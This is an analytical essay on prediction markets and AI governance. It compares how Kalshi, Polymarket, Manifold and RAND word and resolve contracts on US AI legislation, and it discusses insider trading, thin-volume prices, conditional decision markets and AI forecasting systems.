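Kalshi and Polymarket announced tighter rules in March 2026. Kalshi said it would block political candidates from trading on their own campaigns, and people in sport from trading on the sports they work in. Polymarket rewrote its rules to forbid people from trading on confidential information or on outcomes they can influence. Kalshi knows who its customers are and can block some of them in advance, but Polymarket's international venue deals mostly with anonymous wallets, so it will usually have to catch people afterwards. US law already barred federal employees, including members of Congress, from using non-public information from their jobs to trade derivatives.

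The case against such bans is that insiders know the most. If a Senate aide knows that the leadership has dropped a bill, the aide's trades move the price towards the truth before any newspaper reports the decision. A market that excludes everyone with such knowledge can only combine what outsiders have worked out.

But insiders also drive away the people who make trading possible. Take a market maker who thinks a bill has a 20% chance, and suppose that one customer in ten already knows the outcome. The rest buy or sell at random. A buy order is then slightly more likely if the answer is Yes (55%) than if it is No (45%), so the lowest price at which the market maker can sell a Yes share without losing money on average is

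(0.20 × 0.55) / (0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.45) = 23.4 cents

The same calculation for a sell order gives a highest safe bid of 17.0 cents, so the spread has to be at least 6.4 cents. If only one customer in fifty knows the outcome, a spread of 1.3 cents is enough. People with useful but imperfect knowledge will not trade across a wide spread, so the price doesn't reflect what they know.

Insider trading by officials creates other risks. An official who can profit from a decision may delay, leak or change it, and a sudden jump in the price of a contract on a military raid could warn the other side. These risks seem reason enough to bar officials from trading contracts on their own work, even if prices become less informative. The same argument applies to staff at an AI company who trade on when it will release a model, since some of them can influence the date. A company that wants to use its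 employees' knowledge can run an internal market, as Google, Microsoft and Hewlett-Packard have done, without letting staff profit at the expense of outside traders.

A ban shouldn't cover all private knowledge, though. Théo's neighbour polls were private too, and prediction markets are supposed to encourage people to pay for that kind of research.

Bans on insiders may also make prices harder to manipulate. A manipulator can move a price partly because other traders fear that the buyer knows something. If those traders believed that insiders had mostly stayed away, they would be quicker to sell when the price rose without explanation.

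### Reading an unexplained jump

An outsider can rarely find out who made a trade, but can still estimate the probability of the event by weighing the buyer's possible motives. For example, a contract might rise from 10 to 20 cents without news. The right estimate is 20% if the buyer knows something, and 10% if the buyer only wants news coverage of the higher price. A reader who thinks there is a 40% chance that the buyer knows something would therefore estimate 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10%, or 14%.

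The best check is a second venue or an independent forecast, as it was on Intrade in 2012. The 40% should come down if the price of an equivalent contract elsewhere hasn't moved, if the buyer took every offer at once when buying patiently would have been cheaper, or if a group that benefits from the higher number began publicising it within minutes. A new account that buys quietly just before a scheduled announcement is more likely to belong to an insider.

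Waiting to see whether a price move lasts helps in busy contracts, where other traders have usually corrected crude attacks within hours or days, but it helps much less in quiet ones. On Manifold, three-quarters of a 5-point push was still there after a week, so a price may stay at its new level for several days only because nobody has traded against it.

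## A worked case: contracts on United States AI legislation

On June 3, 2026, Kalshi's contract on "AI regulation" becoming law by the end of the year stood at 17%, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*. Polymarket's contract on an "AI safety bill" stood at 9% the same day, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. On the play-money site Manifold, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* had been at 24% in March. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question 1555, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, which covered substantive regulation of AI before 2026, had closed with a forecast of 1%.

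A headline could call any of these numbers the odds that Congress regulates AI. The rules behind them cover different laws.

### Four rules side by side

| | Kalshi | Polymarket | Manifold | RAND 1555 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | A ban on creating products that use large language models, or limits on their training, their uses or trade in them with other countries | A ban on creating or releasing specific AI systems, limits on training or uses, or a human-oversight requirement | A law that explicitly overrides state AI rules, or penalises states for having them | Binding requirements aimed specifically at AI |
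| Route into law | Any | President signs | A federal law "passes" | President signs, or Congress overrides a veto |
| Source | Library of Congress | Official federal information or a consensus of credible reporting | None named | None named |
| Judge | Kalshi staff | UMA holders, if traders challenge two proposals | The question's creator | RAND's forecasting team |
| Deadline | January 1, 2027 | December 31, 2026, 11:59 p.m. ET | January 3, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

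Kalshi's and Polymarket's rules share much of their wording, including an example about stopping AI from "interacting with customers". But Kalshi's apply only to products based on large language models, while Polymarket's cover AI systems of any kind. Only Kalshi's rules have a trade clause, which covers foreign products that Americans use and American products sold abroad. A ban on all exports to one country wouldn't count, but a ban aimed at AI software would.

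RAND's rule is the closest to what most people mean by regulation. To count, a law must mention AI and create binding requirements, such as safety or transparency standards. Research funding, study committees, executive orders and general privacy laws don't count. When the criteria don't cover a case, RAND's team goes by their "spirit", which gives it more discretion than Kalshi has under its closed list.

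### Running bills through the rules

RAND's question ended a year before the others, so the table below applies its rule as if RAND had reopened the question for 2026. The last two rows describe real drafts.

| Bill | Kalshi | Polymarket | Manifold | RAND's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing sexual deepfakes | No | Probably no | No | No |
| Ban on Americans using a foreign chatbot | Yes | Unclear | No | Probably yes |
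| Duty to keep a human overseeing AI systems | Probably no | Yes | No | Yes |
| Law that only blocks state AI rules | No | No | Yes | Probably no |
| House draft, June 2026 | Probably no | Probably no | Yes | Yes |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably yes | Probably yes |

A ban on the foreign chatbot is hard to classify under Polymarket's rule. If the law stopped the company from releasing its chatbot in the United States, it would forbid the release of a specific AI system. If it only stopped people from using the chatbot, UMA voters would have to decide whether a ban on all uses "prevents AI systems from being used in certain applications". If the ban applied only to government phones and laptops, Kalshi's staff would have to decide whether it restricted enough citizens, because Kalshi's rule sets no minimum.

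A human-oversight duty could also resolve Kalshi's contract to Yes if Congress phrased it as a prohibition. The wording "A person must review every AI decision to dismiss a worker" matches nothing on Kalshi's list, whereas "No employer may use a language model to dismiss a worker without review" arguably prevents a use.

The House draft came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on June 4. Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. One safety group thought the plan too weak. Even so, it would put federal safety duties on the companies that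 build the largest models, and people holding Yes on either exchange would probably lose their money if it passed. (This depends on what "address" would require, since a limit on training would count.)

The Senate draft is harder to resolve. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A strict reader of Polymarket's rule would say No, because the power to block a model forbids nothing until somebody uses it. But a voter who thinks the contract is about AI safety bills could easily say Yes.

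Three other Senate proposals were in circulation that month. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Kennedy's bill alongside a safety bill from Josh Hawley and a proposal from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. The Sanders ban would probably satisfy both exchanges' rules, since it would forbid the creation of some AI systems. A kill switch might count as human oversight on Polymarket, but it matches nothing on Kalshi's list.

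### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In 2025, Kalshi had to decide whether a borderline law counted as AI regulation. On May 19, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Kalshi had a contract open on whether AI regulation would become law that year, but it did not pay out.

Robinhood's customers traded the contract on a page titled *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*. According to a note on that page, the act did not count because it punishes publishing the images and does not regulate "the creation, training, use, or export of large language models". A law against using language models to create such images would have counted.

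The ruling is consistent with the rule, but the summary that many customers saw was much looser. As quoted by Quiver Quantitative, a site that tracks market data, the summary covered any bill "regulating AI" and gave bans and limits on training or use only as examples, so a reader would expect other kinds of regulation to count too. By December 2025, Robinhood's version had changed to "regulating large language models". That makes the exclusion clearer, but a ban on deepfake tools might not count either, because many of them are image generators with no language model.

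The 2026 text requires that a bill "must impose one of the following restrictions" and lists them all. Kalshi may have changed what customers see more than the rule itself. The 2025 note already mentioned exports, which are in the full list but not the old summary, so the full terms probably contained the list all along.

RAND avoided the argument by naming the act in its question. RAND described the bill as having passed both chambers and said that it does not directly regulate AI systems or their development, so forecasters knew in advance how RAND would treat it.

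The exclusion matters because Congress may find deepfakes the easiest part of AI to legislate on. In February 2026, traders on Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* put the chance of restrictions on deepfakes of real people by January 3, 2027 at 71%, and the chance of restrictions on models above a certain size or amount of compute at 26%. The market used play money and had few traders, and its prices don't fit well with Kalshi's. Such a restriction on large models is only one of several outcomes that would resolve Kalshi's contract to Yes, yet Manifold's 26% for it alone was higher than Kalshi's 17% for all of them combined four months later.

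### How the 2025 questions ended

RAND's question resolved No, as did Polymarket's 2025 contract, which had the same four categories as its successor, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*. Yes cost a tenth of a cent in the last trades Struct lists for that contract. Kalshi's contract was at 1 cent in December 2025 and almost certainly resolved No as well.

A market on federal preemption came closer to testing its resolution wording. In mid-2025 Republicans tried to put a block on state AI laws into a large budget bill, and traders on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* bet on whether "this provision" would become law. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the provision to comply with Senate rules, and a trader asked whether the new version would still count. Senator Marsha Blackburn then co-sponsored a five-year compromise and turned against it,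 and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the block (Center for American Progress, 2025). The question resolved No, so nobody had to decide how much the provision could change and still count.

These four outcomes are weak evidence of whether the prices were accurate. They all depended on one Congress in one year, and a No was the likely result whether the true probability was 1% or 20%.

Manifold's longer preemption question covers the full two-year Congress and was still open in 2026. Its probability fell from 38% in November 2025 to 24% in March 2026. The House and Senate drafts came later. Both would override state laws, so they should have raised the probability of a Yes on Manifold while hardly affecting Kalshi's contract.

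### A 19-point fall on $1,264

The Polymarket contract for 2026 lost two-thirds of its price in about three weeks, with almost no trading.

| Date | Price of Yes | Total volume since opening |
|---|---|---|
| May 11 | 30 cents | Not listed; no trades in the previous 24 hours |
| May 12 | 27 cents | $98,100 |
| Mid-May | 28 cents | $98,173 |
| June 3 | 9 cents | $99,437 |

The first three rows come from Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, BetaPoly (a demonstration site that uses Polymarket's public data), and an unofficial copy of Polymarket's page. The last row comes from ClearMarket. Between mid-May and June 3, people traded $1,264 worth of shares, with each share counted at $1, as is usual on Polymarket, and the price fell by 19 points.

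On one day in May, the price fell 7 points to 23 cents on $151.51 of trading. According to Orrery's automated summary, the probability had fallen "decisively" and traders might be "reading new information". That is possible, but one person with about $150 and no information could also have caused the drop.

Kalshi's 2026 contract traded even less, with $31 in the day before June 3 and about $7,100 since it opened. Quiver gives a much larger figure of 93,613 "transactions" for Kalshi's contract on AI regulation, but that figure is for the 2025 contract, counted from May 2024, and is probably the number of contracts traded. Using it for the 2026 contract would overstate the volume thirteenfold. Quiver described the 2025 contract as one of the hottest on the platform on a day when 9,330 contracts changed hands. At 6 cents each, Yes buyers would have paid about $560 in total.

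Sites also report different lifetime volumes for Polymarket's contracts. For the 2025 contract, Orrery lists $128,900 and Struct $110,000. For the 2026 contract, Struct's page *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* listed $96,465 in June, less than Polymarket's own page had shown in May, although lifetime volume cannot fall. The sites presumably count trades differently. It is safer to cite the figure on the venue's own page, with the date.

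### Federal review of new models

In mid-May 2026, an unofficial copy of Polymarket's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by May 31?* showed a price of 12% and a volume of $62,961. Unlike the contracts on bills, this one could resolve Yes through an executive order. Trump signed an order on reviewing AI models in June, so the May 31 contract should have resolved No. A reader who took 12% as the chance that Trump would ever order a review would have been badly misled.

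The order would also have made a contract with a later deadline hard to resolve. Companies can choose whether to submit their models, as the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Polymarket's rule required an action that "creates, authorizes, or directs" a federal review process for public releases, and traders holding Yes would have had a good argument that a voluntary process qualifies. One critic quoted in the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* objected that the order was vague even about which models qualify for scrutiny.

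The same order would probably not resolve Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* to Yes. That question, which copies its resolution from Metaculus, requires a new safety requirement to be imposed on a private company, and the order only extends an invitation. The market stood at 26% in May.

### The data-centre moratorium at 93%

Polymarket's "AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?" had the most misleading price in this group, trading at about 93 cents in May 2026. Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a federal moratorium bill in March, so a reader could easily have concluded that the federal government was about to stop data centre construction.

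According to Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*, a bill counts if it suspends approvals for new AI data centres or major expansions "anywhere in the United States", and the text does not limit the contract to Congress. A moratorium on all data centres also counts, as does one that a court blocks after it is signed.

Maine nearly settled the question in April. Its House voted 79–62 and its Senate 21–13 to stop approvals of data centres using 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, as JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026) reported. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill.

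Counties and cities had already acted. A context note on an unofficial copy of Polymarket's page put the price at 92.5% and argued that local pauses, such as 18 months in Manitowoc County and 60 days in Durham, "directly satisfy" the rule. It also said the federal bill faced "steep hurdles". By August, S&P Global was reporting that dozens of counties and municipalities had passed measures to slow or prevent data centres.

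If local pauses clearly counted, the contract should have resolved Yes in May, but it was still open in June. The remaining doubt was probably about the wording. A county ordinance may not be a "bill", and the main source for resolution is official information from "the US Government", which suggests that whoever wrote the rule had federal law in mind. So the 7 cents between the price and $1 mostly reflected uncertainty about how UMA voters might rule.

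The resolution-risk formula shows how little this price reveals about Congress. Suppose a federal moratorium would make a Yes ruling 99% certain. If the chance of a Yes without one is 92.5%, the price implies no chance of a federal moratorium. If it is 91%, the price implies

(0.925 − 0.91) / (0.99 − 0.91) = 19%

Nobody can estimate the chance of a UMA ruling to within 1.5 points, so the contract is no use for forecasting a federal moratorium. It was also small, with a volume of $38,162 in June, and most of the trades Struct lists for mid-May were under $100.

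### From 9 cents to a range

Polymarket's AI safety contract was priced at 9 cents on June 3. A reader might want to use that price to estimate how likely Congress is to put binding safety duties on AI developers in 2026.

**Trading.** A price that fell 19 points on $1,264 of trading should be reported as a range. The best range would come from the orders open that day, but anyone who didn't save them has to use a rougher one. Kalshi's 17% is from the same day and its list overlaps with Polymarket's, so 9% to 17% is a reasonable start. In theory, traders could have profited from the gap. Yes on Polymarket plus No on Kalshi cost about 92 cents, and the pair would lose money only if a law satisfied Kalshi's rule but not Polymarket's, as a ban on using a foreign chatbot might. Traders may have worried about that, or they may have thought the few dollars available weren't worth their time.

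Le's calibration slopes for political contracts more than a month from closing lower Polymarket's 9% to 8% and Kalshi's 17% to 6%. Those slopes come mostly from elections, so the range also includes the unadjusted prices and runs from 6% to 17%.

There is no sign that anyone was trying to push the price down, but doing so would have cost little, which is another reason to keep Kalshi's higher price in the range.

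**Resolution.** This is where the estimate falls apart. A law with binding safety duties might get a Yes ruling 30% of the time if it looked like the House draft, or 80% if it also banned or restricted particular systems. Without such a law, Congress might still pass something narrower that counts, such as limits on chatbots for children or a clause on human control of military AI. Put that at 10%, with a 20–50% chance that the narrower law satisfies the rule, so the chance of a Yes without a safety law is 2–5%. The two ends are then

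(0.06 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 1%

(0.17 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02) = 54%

A range from 1% to 54% is too wide to be useful. The Metaculus-based question can lower the upper bound, because any law that imposed binding safety duties on developers would also count there, as would executive orders. Its few dozen play-money traders put the probability at 26% in May, so by their estimate the chance of such a law was at most 26%. That leaves a range from 1% to 26%, and the second question narrowed it more than Polymarket's price did.

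The contract is a better guide to the question in its own rule, whether a law with one of the four listed provisions will be signed in 2026. Such a law would lead to a Yes perhaps 90–99% of the time, and the chance of a mistaken Yes is perhaps 0–2%. The ends of the range become 0.04 / 0.97 and 0.17 / 0.90, or 4% and 19%. That range is a defensible reading of the 9-cent price as of June 3.

The June estimate is out of date by December. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone, and Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on any of the three Senate bills. The contract cannot resolve before December 31 unless a qualifying bill is signed first. If none had been signed by December 5, 26 of the 211 days after June 3 remained. Spreading the June chance evenly over all 211 days leaves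 0.5% to 3% for the last 26. Congress often passes large defence and spending bills in December, and one of them could contain a listed restriction, so anyone using the upper end should search those bills and then check the current price.

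## Deciding whether a price should inform AI governance strategy

How accurate a price needs to be depends on what a governance team will do with it.

| Use of the price | Cost of a misleading price | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| An alert that something has changed | An hour or so of checking | Someone traded, or changed their orders |
| A probability in a plan | Preparing for the wrong future | A rule that matches the event, and a range that doesn't straddle the point where the plan changes |
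| A choice between policies | Backing a policy that does harm | Evidence about what the policy would cause, which a price alone cannot give |
| A public argument | Misleading people who can't check | The rule, the date, a range, and a second source that agrees |

A sudden price move needs little evidence behind it to be worth checking. Suppose checking takes an hour, and hearing early about a real development saves two working days, or 16 hours. Checking then saves time on average if more than one alert in 16 reflects a real development. By that standard, even a 7-point fall on $151.51 of trading, like the one in Polymarket's AI safety contract, justifies a quick search of the news, but not a change to a forecast.

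### When preparation pays

Take a team that helps state governments write AI laws. A federal law that blocks state AI rules would upset much of its work. Preparing for such a law now costs 40 staff-days and saves 200 if the law passes. If p is the chance that it passes,

expected gain = 200p − 40 staff-days

so preparing pays when p is above 20%.

A probability range of 10% to 30% is too wide to decide whether to prepare, because the expected result runs from a loss of 20 staff-days to a gain of 20. But if preparation took only 10 staff-days, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 5%, and the team should go ahead without refining the estimate. If it took 80, it would be worthwhile only above 40%, and the team should not prepare.

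When the range straddles the threshold, the team can calculate how much better information is worth. Suppose it considers 10% and 30% equally likely to be the right estimate. If it knew which was right, it would prepare only in the 30% case and gain 20 days half the time, or 10 days on average. So it shouldn't spend more than 10 staff-days narrowing the estimate.

Real advice is less reliable. Suppose a panel of forecasters would pick the right one of the two estimates 80% of the time. If it picked 30%, the team's own estimate would rise to 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%, and preparing would have an expected gain of 12 days. The panel would pick 30% half the time, so its advice is worth 6 staff-days. That would justify a two-day consultation but not a two-week study.

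The easiest information to get is usually in a market's resolution rules. For example, a law that only blocks state AI rules would count under Manifold's preemption question, but not under Kalshi's and Polymarket's contracts on AI laws.

Waiting is another way to learn. Suppose a committee votes on the bill in two months. The bill has a 40% chance of passing the committee and can't become law otherwise. Preparing after the vote still takes 40 days, but starting late reduces the time saved to 150 days.

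| Chance of becoming law | Prepare now | Wait for the committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20 days | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | +14 days |
| 30% | +20 days | +29 days |

In the middle row, for example, a bill that clears the committee has a 50% chance of becoming law, so waiting is worth 0.4 × (0.5 × 150 − 40) = 14 days. Waiting is the best choice, or ties for it, anywhere in the range, so the team doesn't need to know whether the chance is 10% or 30%. This would not be true if starting late lost most of the saving.

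### Why a conditional price doesn't show what a policy would cause

A team choosing between policies needs to know what each one would do, and conditional markets seem to offer this. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, show how to build one with ordinary contracts. One contract pays $1 if the United States moves troops, and another pays $1 if it moves troops and there is a war. Dividing the second price by the first gives the chance of war if the troops move. The slides then compare this with the chance of war if the troops stay put, calculated the same way.

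The comparison can mislead even when every trader is right. Suppose Congress is considering a safety law for AI developers, and we want to know whether it would prevent a serious accident. Officials have private evidence about how dangerous the newest models are, and they are more likely to pass the law if that evidence suggests the models are dangerous.

| | Models are dangerous | Models are fairly safe |
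|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the case | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of an accident without the law | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of an accident with the law | 32% | 8% |

The law cuts the risk by a fifth in both columns. But if it passes, there is an 80% chance that the models are dangerous, so well-informed traders would set these conditional prices:

- accident if the law passes: 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 8% = 27%
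- accident if it fails: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

Someone who read these figures as effects would conclude that the law makes accidents much more likely. If Congress instead decided by tossing a coin, the risk of an accident would be 20% with the law and 25% without it. The hidden common cause is how dangerous the models are, because more dangerous models make both the law and an accident more likely.

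Anders_H made this objection in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), and the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives a more recent version in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. For example, a market might show a higher risk of nuclear war if Donald Trump imposes a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Part of the increase would come from the risk of direct combat, and part from what the decision reveals about Trump's mood, and so about what else he might do.

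### Hanson's case for decision markets, and the replies

Hanson has argued since 1999 that organisations should use conditional prices to make decisions, and he named the idea "futarchy" when applied to government. A board could compare a company's expected share price with and without its chief executive, and a legislature could compare expected welfare with and without a bill. The idea is appealing because anyone who knows something relevant can profit by trading on it, even if the decision-makers would not have thought to ask them.

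In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson calls the problem above "decision selection bias" and argues that it is usually avoidable. He says the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then comes out, and someone after that uses the information to decide. If the decision follows directly from the price, or if everyone who knows what the decision-makers know can trade, the decision reveals nothing that traders hadn't already allowed for. Hanson therefore recommends announcing in advance when the decision will be made and letting insiders trade.

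Dynomight replies that putting the market in charge doesn't solve the problem, and illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for B. If B turns out to be the always-tails coin, its price will fall, nobody will flip it, and the trader will get a refund. If it is the always-heads coin, the trader wins.

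Bolton Bailey tested this with an actual market, in which traders learned the truth about coin B a day before the close. Before then, they priced B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted. Dynomight acknowledged that the closing prices were right once the truth was out, but described another version in which the market might close on any day without warning, so the final price could be a misleading one. Hanson accepts that both versions produce badly biased prices, and attributes this to new information that can come out between the price and the decision. For the second version, Hanson proposes holding a separate market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

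Dynomight and Hanson also disagree about what would count as success. When Dynomight asked whether prices in general converge on the effect of a policy, Hanson answered that they converge on whatever conditional estimate makes the most money, and that people should use that estimate. His answer won't satisfy a team that wants to know whether a law prevents accidents, because that team needs to know the law's effect.

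*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further and argues that markets create the bias without any outside help. For example, building a $500 million bronze bull in Times Square would slightly harm national welfare. But if traders believe that a market would approve the bull only when the economy is strong, they will set a high price on "welfare if we build it", and the market will approve it. By the same reasoning, a useful bailout would look harmful because approving it suggests a crisis is coming. The essay concedes that the effect shrinks when traders already know the state of the economy. The effect also depends on traders sharing an arbitrary belief about what approval means, and the essay has little evidence on how often they would.

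The essay's one large-scale example is weak. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features if Ford tested them. Low-priced features did even worse than their prices implied. The essay suggests that traders may have taken the test as a sign of quality. But Ford later told the researchers that some of the features never reached customers, and that it may have cancelled those markets instead of paying out zero. That could explain the result equally well.

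Randomising the decision would remove the bias, because a random decision doesn't depend on any hidden cause. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests a limited form of this, in which the system randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. That would give good estimates of what happens without a change, though Hanson accepts that estimates of what happens with one could still be biased.

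A little randomness doesn't help much if all trades still count. If Congress decided on the AI safety law by coin toss 5% of the time, the conditional prices would move only from 27% and 16% to 26.8% and 16.5%. The alternative is to let trades stand only in the randomised cases and refund the rest. The prices would then show the correct 20% and 25%, but they would also be cheap to manipulate. *Futarchy is parasitic* gives the example of a bad contractor competing for a government contract. Only 1% of cases are randomised, and officials otherwise choose the bidder with the higher price 80% of the time. By holding its price up, the contractor wins the contract in 79.2% of cases and risks its stake in 0.5%. It could therefore commit up to 158 times the contract's value to manipulation before expecting a loss.

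The essay concludes that no design can give causal estimates that people may act on. That seems too strong, since in the randomised cases a coin makes the decision regardless of the prices. Manipulation is a more serious problem, and it gets worse as the share of randomised cases shrinks.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter for AI legislation, where none of Hanson's safeguards applies. Members of Congress have information that traders lack, they don't vote according to a price, and they won't decide bills at random. Both sides would therefore expect a conditional price on a bill to be vulnerable to selection bias. Dynomight recommends having more conditional markets but treating them like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence among several. A grant-maker or AI company choosing among many small projects could meet Hanson's conditions more easily.

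### When acting on a price changes what it means

Unconditional markets can have this problem too. Suppose an AI accident has a 40% chance if nobody intervenes, and a regulator cuts the chance to 10% by intervening whenever the market price goes above 25 cents. A price of 40 cents would be too high because it would trigger the intervention, and a price of 10 cents would be too low because it wouldn't. The price can only settle near 25 cents, with traders unsure whether the regulator will act. It would also settle there if the chance without intervention were 60%, with traders expecting the regulator to be more likely to act. The price would then reveal the regulator's threshold but almost nothing about the danger.

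Publicizing a price can also make it come true. If wavering senators like to join the winning side, a bill might have a 30% chance of passing when its price is 30 cents and a 60% chance when its price is 60 cents. Both prices would be accurate. A lobbying group could then raise the bill's chance of passing by pushing the price from 30 to 60 cents and getting newspapers to report it.

A price also reflects what traders expect its readers to do. Suppose a bill has a 25% chance if a coalition keeps campaigning for it and 10% if the coalition stops, and traders think it is twice as likely to continue as to stop. The price is 20 cents. If the coalition decides that 20% is hopeless and stops, the chance falls to 10%. The coalition should have based its decision on how much its campaign adds, which is 15 points and isn't shown by the price.

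### Forecaster panels and experts

A team that doesn't trust a thinly traded price can ask people for their probability estimates instead. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues at the Good Judgment Project, reports the largest experiment comparing the two methods. The researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a prediction market or to state probabilities in a poll, alone or in teams. Participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons.

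Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. Team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and moved the combined forecast further from 50%. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions, when a governance team has the most time to prepare. The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so a medium-sized organisation could run such a poll, though it would need time to build up forecasters' records.

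Traders in that experiment competed for a ranking rather than money, so the result may not apply to presidential election markets, where traders bet billions of dollars. The result is more relevant to contracts on AI bills, which few people trade. When the project later asked traders to state their beliefs as they placed orders, averaging the market price with their combined beliefs gave more accurate forecasts than the price alone.

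People often say that superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's most accurate participants, beat intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) found that the study behind this claim did not test superforecasters as a separate group. To get the 30% figure, the researchers tried many ways of combining thousands of people's forecasts, picked the best one afterwards, and compared it with a little-used prediction market for analysts. A market of Good Judgment forecasters did about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of forecasts did worse. Much of the advantage therefore came from how the project combined the forecasts rather than from who made them.

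The gap between forecasters and experts is smaller. The only study technicalities and colleagues found that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts gave the forecasters an edge of about 3%. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The groups still disagreed substantially about long-run AI risk after months of discussion, and their similar accuracy on near-term questions hasn't settled which group to believe about long-run ones.

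Like RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has run a forecasting programme for policymakers, called Foretell. In its tournament, a team that included Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times better than a team of supposedly top forecasters. This is one author's account of their own success, but it is a reason to choose panel members by their results on similar questions rather than by reputation. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's 1% forecast on federal AI regulation was good, but almost anyone following Congress would have said No by then, so it is weak evidence of how well the programme forecasts close questions.

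All these studies measure accuracy. They don't show whether a forecast led a government or an AI company to make a different or better decision.

### AI forecasters

AI systems can now produce a second opinion in minutes, but the results depend heavily on how people use them. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six older models only the wording of 3,000 Polymarket questions, with no search tool. On recent questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, where lower is better. This was only slightly better than the 0.216 a forecaster would have scored by always giving the average frequency of Yes.

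Specialised systems do far better. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes them as ordinary frontier models inside a program that takes them through a long research process. Metaculus has tested such systems, or bots, against teams of professional forecasters since 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, gives scores for a team of the best bots, where zero would mean that the bots and the professionals did equally well.

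| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to separate from chance. Combining more bots lowered the score, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. Most of the tournament's questions resolve within months. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the example of how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The tournament's results are therefore a better guide to forecasting near-term events than the long-run effects of a law.

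In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a second test, in which systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all dated from 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute had listed the same problem among its caveats.

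ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, which is the more important problem for anyone comparing an AI forecast with that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what forecasters would score by repeating the price.

| Forecaster, on questions taken from markets | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Typical basic AI model, price hidden | 51.5 |
| Typical basic AI model, price shown | 68.1 |
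| Someone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Dominus found none that clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close. The test was demanding because the price they had to beat was ten days newer than the one they saw. However, an AI forecaster that has seen the market price may largely repeat it. If Polymarket's price is 9% and such a forecaster gives 10%, the team has little more evidence than before, so the team should ask the system to leave market prices out of its research.

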